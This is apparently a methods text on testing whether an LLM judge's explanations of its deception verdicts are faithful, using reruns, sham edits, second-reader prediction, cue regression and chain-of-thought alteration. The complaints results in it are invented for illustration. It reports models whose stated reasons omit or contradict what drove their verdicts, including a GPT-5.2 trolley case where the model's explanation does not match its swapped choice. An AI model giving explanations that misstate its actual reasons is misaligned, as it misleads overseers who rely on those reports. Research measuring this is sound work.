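The F1 score for lies, which made Mistral 7B look accurate on DEFABEL, can hide a change in how readily a model calls a text a lie. Belbachir (2025), in *Cognitive Computing Frameworks for Scalable Deception Detection in Textual Data*, used this score to test CoTAM on messages about weekend plans. In CoTAM, a model gives a verdict with an explanation, criticizes both, and then makes a final decision. Some runs first split each message into short statements.

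On a balanced set, a judge that calls every message a lie gets an F1 for lies of 0.67. Revision raised Gemma 3 27B's F1 for lies on the original messages from 0.19 to 0.62, which is still below that baseline, though Belbachir presents it as a large gain in deception detection. The published F1 scores for the 510 test messages, half of them lies, are also enough to calculate how many verdicts of each kind the models gave.

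| Model | Lies called lies, of 255 | Truths called lies, of 255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 → 207 | 17 → 211 | 52.4% → 49.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68 → 44 | 70 → 46 | 49.6% → 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 42 → 126 | 31 → 129 | 52.2% → 49.4% |

Before revision, Gemma classified almost no writers as deceptive. Afterwards, it classified four in five as deceptive, whether or not they were lying, and its d′ fell from about 0.3 to −0.06. None of the three models became more accurate.

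These counts reproduce the published precision and recall, but the study's accuracy column does not match them. In that column, Gemma's accuracy barely changes, from 48.0% before revision to 48.2% after, while Llama's rises from 48.7% to 54.1%. On the split messages, the published F1 scores are identical before and after revision, but average recall, which equals accuracy on a balanced set, fell by one to five points. The results therefore provide no good evidence that revision improved the verdicts on either version of the texts.

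### Rerunning the judge and editing the cited cue

Testing the reasons takes a different set of experiments, which work whether or not the verdicts are right. In the invented test, the chain-of-thought judge calls 90 complaints deceptive and gives missing detail as a reason for 60 of them. The evaluator first sends those 60 again unchanged, because some verdicts change by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent prompts twice to five language models from 2026, asking which of two answers was better. On one set of user questions, between 2% and 9% of the verdicts changed. They subtract this rate from the effect of an edit:

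excess = share changed by the edit − share changed by a rerun

Next, the evaluator adds the missing cue, in this case two concrete details about the damage. A sham edit adds equally many words in the same place but only restates the complaint in general terms. The results might look like this:

| Change to the 60 complaints | Verdicts that become "truthful" |
|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 4 |
| Two concrete details added | 33 |
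| General restatement of equal length added | 9 |
| Spelling mistakes corrected | 19 |
| As many words changed from British to American spelling | 5 |

Adding the details changed 24 more verdicts than the sham edit did, so missing detail probably affected many of these verdicts, as the judge wrote. Without the sham edit for comparison, we could not rule out that length caused some of the effect.

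*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced an influential version of the edit test. It inserts words into a text and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions them. For 37% to 59% of the texts, depending on the model and dataset, the test found an insertion that changed the prediction but wasn't mentioned in the explanation. Random insertions often produce odd sentences, though, and a model may react to the oddness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) therefore kept only the 5% of insertions that another model rated most natural, because many in the top 20% still read badly.

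Two newer studies show how to control such edits. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) examined models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its sham edits supplied the same number of irrelevant passages in place of the missing evidence. The researchers specified these passages before seeing any outputs. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran each edited prompt 30 times and filtered out edits that changed several things at once. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one run, so the names had caused most of the errors.

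That last problem is hard to avoid with deception. Adding two concrete details to a false complaint can also make it more plausible, and honest customers may give such details more often. If they do, the edit changes the real evidence in the text, and the judge may be sensible to change its verdict. A changed verdict still shows that the judge relied on something in the added sentences. The evaluator should not score the edited texts for accuracy, because the volunteer did not write them.

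Lukassen and colleagues had the same problem when they used CALM, an existing set of bias tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical decision model, which returns only probabilities, from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answer less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

If a verdict does not change, the cited cue either had no effect or had one too small to cross the threshold. If the judge gives probabilities, they can show which. For several of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than ten points on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. If the judge gives only labels, repeated runs can reveal a similar shift.

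An evaluator can also have the judge write the edit. In the test in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), a model rewrites the text to reverse its own verdict, then judges the result in a new conversation. The paper calls such rewrites unreliable as explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures how small the edit is, which is useful because rewriting the whole text could reverse almost any verdict. A small edit that reverses the verdict shows that the judge can find a change that matters, while a failed edit suggests that the judge was wrong about what would change its verdict.

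### Changing something the judge did not mention

None of the 60 explanations mentions spelling, but correcting the mistakes changed 19 verdicts, compared with 5 for the sham edit. The stated reasons therefore omit a feature that affected the verdicts. They could still be right about detail, since detail and spelling can both affect the same verdict. If correcting the spelling had changed no more verdicts than a rerun does, the evaluator could set spelling aside. Other unmentioned features might still matter, so this test can expose an omission but can't prove that an explanation is complete.

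A sham edit is just as important. Lukassen and colleagues added notes saying that an answer came from a member of a certain group, such as women or refugees. These notes changed about 3% of a typical decision model's verdicts, beyond those that change on a rerun anyway, while a neutral note saying "software engineer" changed about 4%. Without the neutral note, the 3% might have looked like prejudice against the groups.

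### Asking a second reader to predict new verdicts

If a judge's reasons describe how it decides, they should help someone predict what it will decide next. Chen and colleagues proposed this test in 2023 and called it counterfactual simulatability. A reader, either a person or another model, sees a complaint, the judge's verdict on it and a similar new complaint, then predicts the judge's verdict on the new one. The reader does this once without the judge's reasons and once with them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both human and model readers.

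Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the reader's accuracy on the complaints rises from 64% to 73%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 36, or 25%. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points for 18 models, which is 11% to 37% of the maximum possible gain. The judging model's own explanations helped more than another model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Their tasks used short profiles with a few fixed features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Complaints vary in many more ways, so the gains on them could be smaller.

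In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

If a reader predicts the judge's verdicts more accurately after seeing its reasons, the reasons carry information about the judge's behavior, which is often what a user needs. This gain does not show that the reasons caused the verdicts. If complaints with few details also contain more spelling mistakes, a reader told that the judge relies on detail will predict many verdicts correctly even if only spelling mattered. If there is no gain, the reasons may be unfaithful or too vague to apply, or the reader may apply them badly. The test also needs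 new complaints with a fair mix of verdicts, because if the judge calls nearly everything truthful, a reader can predict its verdicts without any explanation.

### Estimating the weight of each cue

Regression uses the judge's verdicts on ordinary texts, without editing anything. The evaluator measures a few cues in all 200 complaints, puts them on a common scale, and fits a formula for the log-odds that the judge answers "deceptive":

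log-odds = b + w₁ × details + w₂ × words + w₃ × spelling mistakes + w₄ × negative tone

Suppose the weights are −0.9, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.0. One standard deviation more detail then multiplies the odds that a complaint is accused by about 0.4 (e^−0.9), with the other measured cues held constant. With 200 texts, each weight has a margin of error of at least 0.3, so the small effect of length could be zero.

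The evaluator then asks the judge, in a new conversation, how heavily it weighs each cue. If it ranks tone second and leaves out spelling, its description only partly matches its behavior. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with models they had trained to choose between flats, holidays and other options using random weights. GPT-4o's reported weights correlated at .54 with the weights estimated from its choices. Without that training, the model's reported weights barely matched (.10), so common sense doesn't explain the result. Further training in reporting raised the correlation to .74.

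A close match supports the judge's description of its general habits, but not its reasons for a particular verdict. A poor match may mean that the description is wrong or that the regression lacks an important cue. The regression also can't separate the effects of correlated cues, but the edits can help with this. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted such weights to several judges. The weights were very stable within each judge (reliability .91 to .99) but differed between judges, with an average correlation of .61. *JudgeProfile* notes that the weights describe a judge's behavior, not its internal computation.

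Using only a judge's correct verdicts would mislead, because those verdicts always match the true labels. Any difference between the texts judged truthful and those judged deceptive may therefore only reflect how liars write. Loconte and colleagues found in 2023 that the truthful and deceptive texts their model classified correctly differed in length and complexity, while the misclassified ones mostly did not. They took this as evidence that style influenced the model. But if length had strongly influenced the verdicts, the truthful texts wrongly called deceptive should have differed in length from the deceptive texts wrongly called truthful. The difference was not significant, though each comparison involved only about 200 texts and could have missed a modest effect.

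### Shortening or altering the reasoning

When the judge reasons before its verdict, an evaluator can test the reasoning by altering it. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced several such tests in 2023, in which they cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them or paraphrased them. More recently, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole chain with three dots.

For each of the 60 complaints, the evaluator replaces the sentence in the judge's reasoning that says details are missing with one that says the complaint is detailed, and lets the judge continue from there. Suppose this changes 41 verdicts to "truthful", while paraphrasing the original sentence changes only 5. The judge's verdict then depends on the claim about detail in its reasoning. The edits to the complaint are still necessary, because this result does not show that missing detail in the complaint led the judge to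 write the original sentence.

If cutting or altering the reasoning did not change the verdict, the judge may have reached it before writing the reasoning. The written reasons could still be accurate, because the model may have used the same evidence without writing it down. The judge may also have corrected a false sentence, which the later reasoning will usually show.

The test does not apply to post-hoc explanations, and it requires control over the judge's reasoning. Some commercial models, including two of the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, do not show their reasoning.

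### What to report

The right-hand column gives the invented results for the chain-of-thought judge.

| What to report | Complaints test |
|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Evaluator's packing records and volunteers' photographs |
| Held-out texts | 100 honest and 100 false complaints about picture frames |
| Overlap with development texts | No shared volunteers or products |
| Possible exposure in training | None; texts new and unpublished |
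| Prompt, model version and settings | Fixed before the test, published in full |
| Baselines | Length 54%, sentiment 51%, word frequencies 58% |
| Hits and false alarms | 62 of 100 and 28 of 100 |
| Accuracy with 95% interval | 67% (60% to 74%) |
| d′ and c | 0.89 and 0.14 |
| Comparison with bare verdicts | Better on 22 texts, worse on 8 (exact p = .016) |
| Accuracy on another kind of lie | 54% on accounts of missed trains (47% to 61%) |
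| Accusations that would be right if 5% of complaints were false | 10% |
| Verdicts changed by a rerun | 4 of 60 |
| Verdicts changed by editing the cited cue | 33 of 60, sham edit 9 |
| Verdicts changed by editing an unmentioned feature | 19 of 60, sham edit 5 |
| Second reader's accuracy without and with the reasons | 64% and 73% |
| Estimated cue weights | Details −0.9, words −0.2, spelling mistakes 0.6, tone 0.0 |
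| Verdicts changed by reversing the stated reason | 41 of 60, paraphrase 5 |
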